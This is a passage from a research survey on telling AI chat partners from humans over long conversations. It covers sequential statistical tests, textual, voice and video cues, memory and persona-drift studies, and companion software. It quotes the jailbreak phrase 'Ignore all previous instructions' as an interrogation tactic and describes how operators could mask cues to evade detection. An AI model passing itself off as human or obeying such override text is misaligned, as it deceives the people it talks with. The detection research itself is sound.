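Asking questions can help even more. Schnell points out that an interrogator partly controls the two distributions, because each line of questioning has its own TV. A good interrogator looks for the one that best separates humans from machines. If 90% of machines and 10% of humans gave a telltale answer to a question, each response to it would provide about 1.76 nats of evidence on average. Three different questions this good would provide as much evidence as the 375 messages.

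### Stopping without accusing humans

A simpler method would be to run a detector on every message and conclude that the partner is an AI as soon as it flags one. This fails in a long conversation. If the detector is right about 99% of human messages, it has about a 98% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 375 human messages.

The likelihood-ratio test avoids this problem. If the partner is human, the average multiplier is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so the odds behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1-in-99 chance of ever reaching $99. Likewise, a judge who waits for odds of 99 to 1 will wrongly accuse at most about 1% of humans, however long the conversation runs, provided the assumed rates are right.

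*Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Chen and Wang, 2024) presents a practical version that doesn't need the exact rates. The program starts with an imaginary dollar. Each time a text arrives, an existing detector scores it and a randomly chosen human text. The program bets on the difference between the scores and adjusts its bets as it learns. If the source writes like the human texts, the program can't expect to make money. If its money passes a set amount, such as $20 for a 5% false positive rate, it declares the source a machine.

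Researchers tested the program on news about the 2024 Olympics written by humans and by three Google models. With the best detectors and ideal settings, it identified a machine after about 100 articles. When it had to estimate the settings from the first few articles, it often took about 300, and some versions exceeded their false positive limit. Much of the delay came from caution about false positives. A cruder test usually caught the machines after its first batch of 25 articles but flagged too many humans.

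### Evidence that repeats itself

All these calculations treat messages as independent samples, which is hard to defend for a conversation, because every message comes from the same person or persona. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt told the model never to use an apostrophe. If one human in five texts the same way, a judge who notices this habit can multiply by five the odds that the writer is a machine. But once the habit is clear, further missing apostrophes add no evidence, because a human with the same habit would leave them out too. A test that multiplied the odds again after every message would soon give a probability close to 1 from a single clue.

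The emoji test has the same flaw, because it assumes that every human uses emojis in 10% of messages. A person who uses them in 15% would look exactly like the machine, and after about 375 messages the test would typically put the odds at 99 to 1 against that person being human. With more messages, the judge can measure a partner's habits more precisely, but still has to know beforehand how many humans share them.

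Chen and Wang partly deal with this by allowing for some difference between human writers. Their program flags a source as a machine only if its average score differs from that of the human texts by more than this allowance. This protects unusual people, but a machine that stays within the allowance can go undetected indefinitely.

Chakraborty and colleagues extended their theorem to messages that depend on each other. They divide the text into groups, such as topics, and assume the groups are independent. Group j has c_j samples, and ρ_j measures how strongly earlier samples influence the next one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The formula for the required number of samples, n, gains extra terms that grow with the sum of (c_j − 1)ρ_j over all groups.

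This works well if a conversation keeps moving to new topics and each group stays small. If one persona shapes every message, the whole conversation is a single group. The sum is then roughly nρ, which grows as fast as n does, so each additional message raises the number of messages required. The proof gives a guarantee only if ρ is less than half of δ, or 0.025 in the emoji example, and with a consistent persona ρ could easily be higher. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that any machine will be detected if the chat is long enough.

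*Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) makes a similar assumption in analysing how well software can find the passages of a text that contain a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that some models add to their output. It assumes that the dependence between words weakens quickly with distance. This may be reasonable for ordinary text, but a persona prompt influences the last message of a conversation as much as the first.

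Messages that any human might have sent also slow a judge down. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a share α of a machine's sentences are indistinguishable from human ones, the main term in its theorem on how much text detection needs grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². Exposing a machine that sends "ok" or "haha" half the time would therefore take about four times as many messages. Such messages are probably far more common in chat than in the longer texts the paper studied.

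Dependence between messages can also help detection, because the way two partners influence each other can be a clue. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, measured sentence complexity in five sets of human conversations in English, German and Japanese. Partners' sentences tended to become more alike in complexity over a conversation, and a control with shuffled turns confirmed that this wasn't due to chance. In chats between humans and language models, no individual measure of complexity showed significant convergence. A classifier that used these measures was 96% accurate at detecting chats with a language model.

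This kind of evidence needs a conversation of some length, because convergence can't be measured in a single message. But the accuracy figure probably overstates how well the method works. The human conversations included people explaining a board game, while the chatbot conversations were ordinary requests. The classifier may therefore have learned differences between these activities in addition to differences between humans and machines. A model with a persona might also adapt more to its partner.

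### Wrong beliefs and moving targets

The likelihood-ratio test also requires the judge to know how humans and machines behave. Schnell argues that neither human nor machine writing has a single distribution. People differ in age, education and native language, and a model's output changes with its version and prompt. A detector therefore has to deal with two families of distributions that both change over time.

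A longer conversation can make a judge's verdict worse if the judge has wrong beliefs about how humans and machines write. Suppose a judge thinks that emojis are a human habit and swaps the human and machine emoji rates. Each machine message then moves their score in the wrong direction by 0.0122 nats on average, and after about 375 messages they are 99% sure that the machine is human. Something like this may have happened when interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games. Without feedback, such interrogators could grow more confident over time without becoming more accurate.

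The machine's behaviour may also change during the conversation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) reports that people's ratings of a model's replies fell slightly from turn to turn, while ratings of human replies rose. This fits the decline that X-TURING found over 110 turns, and it would make later messages more informative than earlier ones. *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary* (2025) found that statistical properties shifted within 28% of machine texts, compared with 15% of human texts, so these shifts may also be a clue.

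But a developer who knows about a clue can remove it. Software that counted a persona's emojis could hold them at 10%, and the test would then gain nothing from new messages. The software could even use fewer emojis for a while, erasing the earlier evidence by bringing the total back to a human level. A test that relies on several clues, and keeps some of them secret, would be harder to defeat this way.

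### What the experiments show so far

The clearest improvement in detection as conversations get longer comes from Li, Han and Yuan (2024), in *SPADE*. They took 616 typed conversations in which people booked hotels, and used GPT-3.5 and Llama 70B to produce new versions with a machine as the customer. They trained detectors on complete conversations, then tested them on only the first one to four customer messages.

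The table shows the macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for humans and machines) of one detector, a small language model called RoBERTa.

| How the machine conversations were made | 1 message | 2 messages | 3 messages | 4 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models talked to each other | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One model wrote the whole conversation | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| A model paraphrased a human conversation | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

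Every score rises with each message, and so do the scores of the two other detectors that Li and colleagues tested this way. The scores rise much faster than in the emoji example, presumably because the detectors could use many clues and the models did little to avoid detection.

Some of the improvement may come from the test set-up. The detectors were trained on complete conversations, so a single message was unfamiliar as well as short. When two models had talked to each other, a simpler detector scored 0.91 on the first message alone, which suggests that RoBERTa missed some of the evidence there. Li and colleagues also dropped conversations with too few messages from the longer tests, so the four columns don't cover exactly the same conversations. Results from four messages about a hotel also don't show what happens after 400 messages with a persona.

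Chakraborty and colleagues also found that detection improved with length in news articles and Wikipedia passages. In one test, giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. That gain is larger than the theory would usually predict. If the scores followed bell curves, doubling independent evidence would raise the AUROC to about 0.81. The researchers built the pairs from a limited pool of texts, so the same text may have appeared in both training and testing.

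Other results are less clear. Bouleimen and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on detection by people reading Reddit threads. *DialogueForge* (2025) reports two tests in which LLM judges read simulated chatbot conversations of 6 and 12 messages. When the judge had to say whether an AI was involved, fewer of the longer conversations passed as human. When the judge compared simulated conversations with real ones, length made much less difference, perhaps because the judge already identified most of the short simulated conversations.

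These results are compatible with the theory, which describes the best possible judge. A real judge may get tired, look for the wrong things or have nothing left to gain. The theory doesn't show that a real judge will find the extra evidence, or that one partner will keep supplying it, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the results.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

No published study appears to have measured how evidence accumulates over hundreds of messages from one convincing persona. To do so, researchers could have a current model play several hundred characters and recruit a similar number of people of matching ages and backgrounds. Each character and person would exchange at least 1,000 messages with a partner over several weeks. The researchers would train detectors on some characters and people and test the detectors on the rest, so that a detector couldn't succeed by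 memorising a single persona.

Researchers would then cut every test conversation at 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 messages, which avoids the bias that early stopping can cause. Live interrogators can choose their questions, so they would need a separate test with randomly assigned time limits, from ten minutes to several hours.

The most informative test would compare detectors' accuracy on 100 messages from one partner with their accuracy on one message each from 100 partners, either all human or all machine. Messages from different partners are much closer to the independent samples in the theorem. If accuracy rose steadily with messages from different partners but levelled off with a single partner, the likely reason would be that each persona soon stops providing new clues. A machine that went undetected for its first hundred messages could then probably go undetected for the next thousand.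 If accuracy rose equally fast in both cases, a detector given enough messages would eventually catch almost any machine whose behaviour still differed from a human's.

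## Cues within a single conversation, and which of them newer models have lost

How fast evidence builds up in a conversation depends on which cues the machine still gives. A plain chatbot writes long, tidy messages, answers at once and seems to know about everything. Habits like these can disappear for three different reasons:

- Developers train a new model that behaves differently.
- Someone writes a prompt that asks the model for another manner.
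- Software around the model changes the timing or form of its messages.

Only a change in the model itself removes a cue for all its users. If a prompt hides the cue, the cue comes back when somebody uses the same model without that prompt.

Few studies have followed one cue through several generations of models, but prompts and software seem to have hidden more of the familiar cues than new models have removed. GPT-4.5, for example, was far more convincing as a human with a persona prompt than without one. New models also have recognisable habits of their own. Pangram had trouble detecting GPT-5.4's writing, but an update greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the model's style had changed but could still be distinguished from human writing.

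### Popular questions and effective ones

Jones and Bergen sorted their interrogators' questions into strategies and checked how often each strategy coincided with a correct verdict. Interrogators made small talk, for example about the witness's day or job, in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested the witness's awareness of its surroundings, such as the weather or the look of the game, in 13%. Only 12% of games included the kind of knowledge and reasoning questions that Turing had imagined.

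Interrogators were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate answers about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, because their training text is full of such descriptions.

Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak. A jailbreak is a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions." It can work because the persona prompt and the interrogator's messages reach the model as one long text, so the model may follow a command in a message instead of the prompt. Nonsense may work because it is unlike most of the conversations the model learned from.

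Few interrogators tried either approach, and Jones and Bergen warn that those who did may simply have been more skilful. The averages also cover every kind of witness, including ELIZA and the models without a persona, so they don't show that odd messages expose a convincing persona. Randomly assigning strategies to interrogators would address both problems. Developers have good reason to train models to resist jailbreaks, so this cue may be becoming less reliable, but no published Turing test appears to have included a check of this on a current model.

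Similarly, the reasons interrogators gave most often for their verdicts were not the most accurate. They most often cited the witness's style of writing (27%) or the way the conversation flowed (23%), and many just had a feeling. Dolan (2026) writes in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that judges took typos, gaps in knowledge and direct, informal answers as signs of a human. Two of these signs worked well, since verdicts were most accurate when they were based on how a witness handled questions (one interrogator complained that a witness "always asks question back") or on something the witness didn't know. Typos fall under style, the most common category of reason but not the most accurate.

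### Wording, length and spelling

Chatbots usually write long, grammatical messages, probably because their later training rewards complete, polished answers. About 21% of the explanations that Bouleimen and colleagues studied from their best-scoring readers mentioned formal or unnatural wording, and 14% mentioned length. But the AI-generated Reddit comments were about as long as the real ones, so readers can't have been noticing much extra text. The researchers suggest that the models said less in the same number of words.

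Prompts and software can easily change length and spelling, as they did in Jones and Bergen's games and the week-long WhatsApp study. Even where clean spelling remains, it can mislead a judge. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) describes a live group activity in which middle schoolers voted out players they thought were AI. One explained that "Kids don't use grammar when typing". Another had voted out two humans in the first round, one because he "was talking like an AI".

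Word choice is harder to disguise. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, put 786 people into groups of three for ten-minute text chats on tasks such as inventing a film plot. Some of the teammates were language models prompted to use casual language, occasional imperfections and self-corrections. Afterwards, the participants labelled 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but also 28% of the human ones, so their labels barely distinguished the two.

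However, Yan and colleagues could identify the AI with a simple statistical model built from features of each teammate's messages. When tested on new groups with one AI and two humans, the model picked out the AI 95% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The AI teammates used fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and more conversational expressions.

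Participants were less likely to suspect a teammate who sounded conversational, although this last sign strongly indicated a machine. The prompt had asked the models to sound casual, and they may have overdone it. The students who read transcripts for Rathi and colleagues may have noticed the same thing when they eventually became suspicious of overdone slang. Both prompts seem to have introduced a new cue while hiding another.

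Repetition is a similar case. Participants who suspected a teammate of being an AI often wrote that it repeated itself or seemed scripted, but Yan and colleagues measured a more varied vocabulary in the AI teammates than in the human ones. Both could be true if a model keeps making the same point in different words.

Pagan and colleagues also found that the most useful cues changed as the prompts improved. When their models had only a description of the user they were imitating, hashtag and emoji counts were among the best cues for recognising machine replies on X. Once the prompts included examples of the user's writing and relevant earlier posts, those counts mattered less, and average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms. Function words are mostly short, so word length may partly reflect the same pattern that Yan and colleagues measured.

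Neither result guarantees that word choice will reveal whether a given stranger is a machine. Yan and colleagues trained and tested their statistical model on AI teammates that all followed similar prompts, and an AI with a different persona could use words differently. People also can't easily count function words while chatting.

### Reply speed

A plain chatbot's instant replies were once a good cue, but software can easily delay them. Jones and Bergen delayed each AI message according to its length and the length of the message before it. Yan and colleagues had their AI teammates post at irregular intervals.

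Participants in Yan and colleagues' study were still more likely to suspect teammates of being AI if they replied quickly. But timing did not reliably separate the AI from the humans in groups with one AI, and across all the groups, slower replies indicated an AI. Leaving timing out of the statistical model did not reduce its accuracy (the AUROC was 0.983 either way). Anyone who relies on speed in a text chat today will therefore catch AIs whose operators were careless about timing, but will also accuse humans who type fast.

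### Knowing too much and too little

Language models can answer questions on almost any subject because their training text is so broad. Few people can, so not knowing something has become a sign of being human. One of Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged a witness to be human because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." This reasoning can also mislead judges. One Loebner judge mistook a woman for a machine because she knew so much about Shakespeare.

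Better models can answer more questions correctly, so this cue should be getting stronger in models that answer as well as they can. Instructions to hold back can hide it, as those in GPT-5.2's prompt did in the Finnish experiment.

A language model also lacks knowledge that a person in the same situation would have. Its training stops at some date, and it has no access to what friends or classmates have in common. Prompts can fill some of these gaps, but Jones and Bergen suggest that their students could still have checked whether a witness knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. However, the students' advantage over the Prolific workers was largest for questions about logic, maths and current events, which depend little on knowing the campus.

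The middle schoolers in *Detecting AI Impostors* noticed a subtler sign. They had given the AI players facts about themselves, such as their hobbies, and the AI players kept repeating those facts. One child said that the AI talked about "everything we told them and nothing else", whereas a friend wouldn't tell you something you already knew. The children first looked at language, then turned to limitations like this one as they gained experience. The evidence comes only from the children's own accounts, with no measure of how often the method worked. But the cue may be hard to remove, because adding facts to the prompt doesn't specify which ones a friend would leave unsaid.

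### Emotional tone

Chatbots tend to write pleasantly, even when they imitate people who don't. Pagan and colleagues trained a classifier on features that a person can interpret, to see which ones separated human replies from machine replies. On X, Bluesky and Reddit, toxicity (a program's estimate of how rude or hostile a text is) was among the most useful features for nearly every model. The models and the humans also differed in how often they used words for positive emotion, affection and optimism.

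Training a model to be a polite, helpful assistant is a likely cause. Pagan and colleagues found models with this training (instruction-tuned models) easier to detect than those without it (base models). Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was about as detectable as much smaller models, or more so, but it is only one large model and is far behind current ones.

Better prompts removed many, but not all, of the emotional differences. On X, the number of word categories that commonly separated humans from machines fell from 15–20 to seven, and only three of the nine models still showed any of these differences. Positive emotion still distinguished some models from humans on X and Bluesky, and negative emotion did on Reddit. Toxicity rose in importance on X and Reddit, but importance is relative and can rise when other features fade, so the increase doesn't mean that the models became politer.

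Human readers also notice tone. In Bouleimen and colleagues' study, nearly half of the answers from the best-scoring readers mentioned it, especially a lack of sarcasm, irony and humour. Some of Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked ELIZA as the human over a real person because its replies seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI.

Jones nevertheless says, in Dolan's article, that models with the right prompt can show "the same tone, directness, humor and fallibility as humans". This may be compatible with the measured differences, because a small average difference that a classifier can use across thousands of replies is little help to an interrogator judging one witness, and plenty of real people are polite. A positive tone still seems to be one of the most durable textual cues, but it is weak evidence that any particular stranger is an AI.

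### Readiness to disagree

Chatbots also tend to agree too much, probably for the same reason. About 19% of the answers from Bouleimen and colleagues' best-scoring readers mentioned excessive agreement or a lack of personality. One of the middle schoolers recommended accusing other players openly, because the AI players rarely accused anyone.

Yan and colleagues tested whether disagreement makes a machine harder to recognise. They prompted some AI teammates to be supportive and others to be sceptical and raise objections. Participants rated the sceptical teammates as much less supportive and more quarrelsome, but their ability to detect AI was at chance with both kinds. Since a prompt can make a model disagree, disagreement doesn't prove that a conversation partner is human.

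Participants rated the sceptical teammates as less trustworthy, giving them an average of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6 for the supportive ones. A scammer who wants a victim's trust would have a reason to keep the model agreeable, so the cue may remain in the cases where it matters most.

The table sums up the cues in text. "Hidden" means that the underlying habit usually remains and may reappear without the prompt or software.

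| Cue | Evidence | Present status |
|---|---|---|
| Long, formal messages | Reasons given by readers in the study by Bouleimen and colleagues | Hidden by prompts |
| Clean spelling and punctuation | Reasons given by interrogators and by children in *Detecting AI Impostors* | Hidden by prompts or software |
| Word length and function words | Measurements by Pagan and colleagues and Yan and colleagues | Still measurable, but people miss it |
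| Very fast replies | Timing data from Yan and colleagues | Hidden by software |
| Too much knowledge | Accurate verdicts in the games run by Jones and Bergen | Hidden by prompts; otherwise probably stronger in newer models |
| Missing or misused shared knowledge | Children's accounts in *Detecting AI Impostors* | Partly hidden by prompts |
| Positive tone, little hostility | Measurements by Pagan and colleagues and Yan and colleagues | Weaker with good prompts, but still measurable |
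| Excessive agreement | Reasons given by readers; test by Yan and colleagues | Hidden by prompts, at some cost in trust |
| Odd replies to nonsense or jailbreaks | Accurate verdicts in the games run by Jones and Bergen | Unknown for current models |

### Voice

Speech gives a listener many more cues. For *Human or Machine?*, researchers recorded volunteers talking to nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. They asked 397 people to listen to recordings and say whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

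In English, listeners judged real people to be human 86.7% of the time. The highest rate for a machine was 37.8%, from a text-to-speech program reading a prewritten script. The best live conversational system, Kimi-K1.5, reached 30.8%. In Chinese, the rates were 70.0% for people and 23.0% for the best live system.

The length of a recording made no significant difference to listeners' accuracy. They were right about the live systems between 77% and 86% of the time in every length band, with no clear trend. This is weak evidence about long conversations, because no recording lasted more than a minute. The researchers had also evened out the pauses between speakers and discarded recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, which removed cues that listeners to a real call would have had.

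Thirty-six graduate students rated the recordings on 18 traits to identify what gave the systems away. The systems came close to humans at remembering what the other speaker had said and at staying coherent, although a minute is too short to test memory well. They did worse on rhythm, intonation and stress, rarely used fillers such as "um" or made breathing sounds, and sounded emotionally flat. They also thanked, apologised and agreed too much. When a speaker mentioned a five-day trip to Korea, one answer began "That's absolutely amazing—fantastic choice!"

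Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed these ratings and changed 29% of the scores, by an average of two points on a five-point scale. The final ratings may therefore partly reflect what the experts expected machines to sound like. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may have lost some of these cues.

### Video

For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 video calls between paid volunteers and AI agents with synthetic faces and voices. The volunteers expected to meet a "study representative" and had to stay for at least ten minutes. The agents ran on several language models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4-mini, and were instructed to present themselves as human.

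Afterwards, 80.5% of the volunteers said they had realised within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI, and another 13.0% within 30 seconds. Only 1.0% said they had never realised. These detection rates are probably too high, because the researchers revealed that the partner was an AI before asking. Some volunteers may have been reluctant to admit they were fooled, or may have remembered an early doubt as certainty. One volunteer who said they needed more than five minutes also wrote that the cues had been there "from the very beginning". A button that volunteers could press when they became suspicious would have given better data.

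Most of the cues they named would be hidden in a text chat. The most common was unnatural movement (18.0% of responses), followed by the voice (16.1%) and facial expressions (11.3%). Slow replies accounted for only 6.6%, although the agents took 3.8 seconds on average to respond, compared with about a quarter of a second between people talking face to face. Those who recognised the face within seconds had no need to notice the delay. A machine on a video call risks replying too slowly because it has to process speech, write an answer and turn it back into speech, whereas in a text chat the risk is replying too quickly.

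The agents also said 46% more words than the volunteers in almost the same amount of speaking time. Some agents made mistakes that would have been hard to explain away. They couldn't end a call, which led to long exchanges of goodbyes, and two suddenly switched to another language.

Volunteers found what the agents said more convincing than how they looked, giving the conversation's content the largest share of "very realistic" ratings and the picture the largest share of unrealistic ones. Detection software did best on the transcripts. Desklib, a text detector, had an AUROC of 0.93 for agents from one avatar company and 0.81 for those from another, while the best audio detector reached 0.85 and 0.73 respectively. But Binoculars, another text detector, scored 0.50 on the same transcripts, which is no better than guessing.

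## Cues that take days or weeks to appear

Someone who texts with a stranger for a month can notice things that no single conversation would reveal. A human acquaintance remembers last week's talk, has a consistent personality, knows that the weekend has passed, sometimes writes first, and has new experiences between conversations. A language model does none of this on its own, so anything that carries over from one day to the next has to come from the software around it.

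Gressel and colleagues tried to remove several giveaways from their WhatsApp agent, including instant replies, a lack of initiative, no sense that a new day had begun, and poor memory of earlier conversations. They also expected a plain model to be too consistent, because believable people have quirks, contradict themselves a little and forget things. The agent therefore has to remember more than a plain model does, but not so much that it seems inhuman. Their software worked for a week, which they acknowledge is too short to show whether a persona can last.

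### Memory of earlier conversations

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Software can fill this window with old messages, but over a long acquaintance there are eventually too many to fit. The alternative is to store summaries or single facts and search them when a new message arrives. A summary loses whatever seemed unimportant at the time, such as a dog's name. A search can miss a relevant memory that is worded differently. For example, "Shall we go away in August?" may not bring up "Mum's operation is on the 12th".

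Researchers measure conversational memory by asking models questions about long conversation histories. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) ran several memory systems on four main tests under the same conditions, with GPT-5.6-luna writing the answers. LoCoMo covers conversations of several hundred turns, and LongMemEval includes questions that require combining facts from separate sessions. BEAM uses much longer histories, which were a million tokens long in this study. STALE tests whether a model detects that stored information is out of date.

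| Memory method | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | BEAM | STALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 6.8% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| Recent messages in the prompt | 93.8% | 51.0% | 29.9% | 69.8% |
| Mem0 (extracts short facts) | 81.2% | 71.0% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 (links facts in a graph) | 89.4% | 71.2% | 59.7% | 56.5% |
| MilaMem (keeps messages as written) | 81.6% | 73.2% | 57.3% | 56.2% |

Longer contexts have nearly solved the problem for short histories, since putting the messages in the prompt gave the best LoCoMo score. On BEAM, where the prompt held only about an eighth of the history, the best memory system doubled the score. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), which introduced BEAM, reported an average improvement of 3.5–12.7% from its own memory add-on, though with different models and baselines.

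Companies that sell memory systems report higher scores. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports 92.0% on LongMemEval for its product, but notes that such scores depend heavily on the answering model and the judge. The product scored 75.2% on the hardest category, questions that require joining facts across sessions. These questions come closest to testing what an acquaintance does without effort, such as realising that the sister visiting in May is the one you fell out with in March.

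Updating a memory is harder than storing one. Goel and colleagues found that requests to change a stored fact took effect at most 3.7% of the time, and that the best system erased only 47% of the facts users asked it to forget. Some of these systems were not built to edit memories on request, so better software could raise the figures a lot.

The model itself can also lose track of what the user has decided. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks such as working out the price of four bags. In some conversations the user suggested buying two bags instead, then dropped the idea. The models were 91.7% accurate when one message contained the whole task, 55.4% when the user revealed it over several turns, and 47.4% when the user also proposed and rejected a change. Most of the drop in accuracy came from spreading the task over several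 turns, and calculations and code differ greatly from friendly chat. But over a few months, a partner who treated everything you had mentioned as still true would make mistakes such as asking about a job you had decided not to take.

Long-term users of companion chatbots notice such lapses. According to research cited by Brunet, failures of memory and continuity are among their main complaints. The search terms used to sort users' posts in *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) include "doesn't remember", "short memory" and "lost memory". But these users know they are talking to a program, so their complaints don't show that the lapses would expose a disguised one. When the WhatsApp agent forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, an excuse such as "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" was enough to cover the lapse.

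Remembering can look artificial too. The companion users in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) felt that being remembered showed care, but they preferred a partner that acted on what it knew without announcing that it remembered. The children who caught AI players reciting facts about them had noticed the same fault. Some developers now build in forgetting. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), a study of open-source companion software, describes a component that lets memories fade unless they are important, emotionally intense or often recalled.

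### Staying in character

Models can gradually slip out of character, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews one explanation, that the persona prompt makes up less and less of the text the model is processing and so has less influence on each reply. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama 2 had already drifted within eight rounds of talking to itself.

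Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed seven models through more than 100 rounds each. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In some dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for practical help, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and tested the model's behaviour at each.

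In both kinds of dialogue, the models gradually lost their personas and answered more like the same model with no persona. Every dialogue still fitted in the context window, so a bigger window alone wouldn't have prevented this. The personas faded faster when the user wanted practical help, so someone who suspects that a new friend is an AI might learn more by asking for a recipe every day than by asking about the friend's childhood. I expect a smaller effect with an ordinary persona, which already sounds more like an assistant than a vampire does. The models tested are also more than a year old.

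How a model's character drifts depends on the subject. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), models with no persona prompt stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. A conversation about feelings may therefore do little to reveal the usual assistant character.

Newer models still drift, but to very different degrees. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models from 10 organisations on long coding sessions. Some moved away from their assistant manner almost immediately, some after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Compressing the earlier text didn't reliably bring the manner back, but a reminder of the intended character helped every model. The models were continuing sessions produced by another model, so they might behave differently in their own.

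An agent can lose its persona when the software doesn't keep resending the persona prompt. In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, told its user that it couldn't message him on Discord, the app they were using, and spoke of Paul as someone else. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, traced this to the software, which kept the conversation history but sent the persona prompt only at the start of a session. When he reproduced the fault, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong, compared with none of 20 when the software sent the persona with every turn.

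Even 15 automated checks in a row did no harm with the persona in place, so long repetition was not the cause. Without the persona, a single check was enough to cause the problem, although a rich conversation with a human could sustain the Paul persona for at least one more turn. Contradicting the agent restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 cases. When 18 agents that seemed to have recovered were later asked "who am I talking to right now?", only one still answered as Paul. Paul was openly an AI, so a model instructed to pose as a human might answer differently.

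Sending the persona every time is easy, and this agent's software now does so by default. A builder has less control over the model itself. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) reports that users of companion chatbots grieved when an update changed a partner's personality, and that some noticed changes even when the model version was supposedly the same. A chatbot posing as a person could also change overnight if its provider withdrew the model, and no prompt would fully hide the change from someone who had known it for months.

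### A sense of elapsed time

Software can give a model the date, but the model still has to infer what a gap of several weeks means. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* using invented conversations. For example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, then comes back on 5 June and asks how to spend the evening.

The models could look up the date, and most did. Yet 42 of the 92 answers that followed a lookup still treated the appointment as upcoming, for instance by telling the user to rest before it. In many cases the model's reasoning already included the fact that the date had passed. The mistake was no less common after a longer gap. When the software supplied the clock reading, the mistake appeared in 18 of 93 answers after 30 days and 30 of 93 after 120 days.

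Switching to a better model eliminated the error, and so did adding software that explicitly stated that the appointment had passed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 answers and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21, while the added software stopped it in every model. Stating only the length of the pause may not be enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) compared models' decisions about when to look something up again with people's preferences, and found that adding the elapsed time improved the match by at most 4%.

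All the appointments in the experiment by Su and colleagues came from synthetic Chinese service chats, and the stored notes included a plan to "rest tonight", which made the mistake easier to make. Still, the experiment suggests a natural test, which is to see whether the chat partner asks how the check-up went, as a friend who knew about it would.

### Writing first, and having something to write about

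Builders usually let a model write first by adding a timer, often called a heartbeat, that prompts it at intervals to either act or do nothing. Feng and colleagues read the code of twelve open-source projects, including four complete companion systems, and found several versions of this. One program prompts the model after a set period of silence and sends whatever the model writes unless it explicitly opts out. Another uses a long silence as a cue for a light greeting. A third stops making contact after the user has said goodbye.

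A partner who never writes first is therefore at most a sign of a plain chatbot, and some people never write first either. The content of the messages may be more revealing, because people often write when something has happened to them, whereas a program on a timer writes whether or not it has news. Feng and colleagues found that the assistant programs needed a useful reason to make contact, while the companions could write just to maintain the relationship.

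Software can also give a companion news to report. A companion called pulse can explore, create something, contact the user or rest when its heartbeat wakes it. Even if it rests, the program saves a short note about the afternoon and gives it to the model at later heartbeats, so the model can tell the user what it "did". If the program's records of itself and the relationship haven't changed for 30 days, it prompts the model to revise them. These descriptions come from the code, and Feng and colleagues didn't run the programs to see how convincing the result was.

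Some evidence suggests that users like it. In *Toward Natural and Companionable Virtual Agents via Cross-Temporal Emotional Modeling* (2026), ten participants commented on a companion's continuing daily life. One said, "It said it was practicing long jump today—felt like real life progress." Feng and colleagues also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One had mentioned her regret about a school she never attended, and after a scheduled wake-up, her companion looked up the school's website without being asked. She had set the timer herself but was still moved, because "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment".

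### Brunet's conjecture

A machine can invent events in its life, but they have no real consequences for it. Brunet argues that this will eventually show. He breaks a person's observable identity into six parts: the machinery that produces behaviour, dispositions, memory, the way experience changes the person, the current situation, and events with lasting consequences. He expects short tests to depend mostly on the first two, medium-length tests on memory and the current situation, and tests lasting months on how someone changes and the consequences they live with.

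His conjecture is that the easier it is to copy an agent or restore it from a backup, the more its behaviour will differ from a person's over a long period. A person who lent a friend a month's rent and never got it back will be warier next time. An operator could restore an agent to its state from the day before the loan, and the lesson would be gone. Brunet makes the conjecture depend on four hypotheses:

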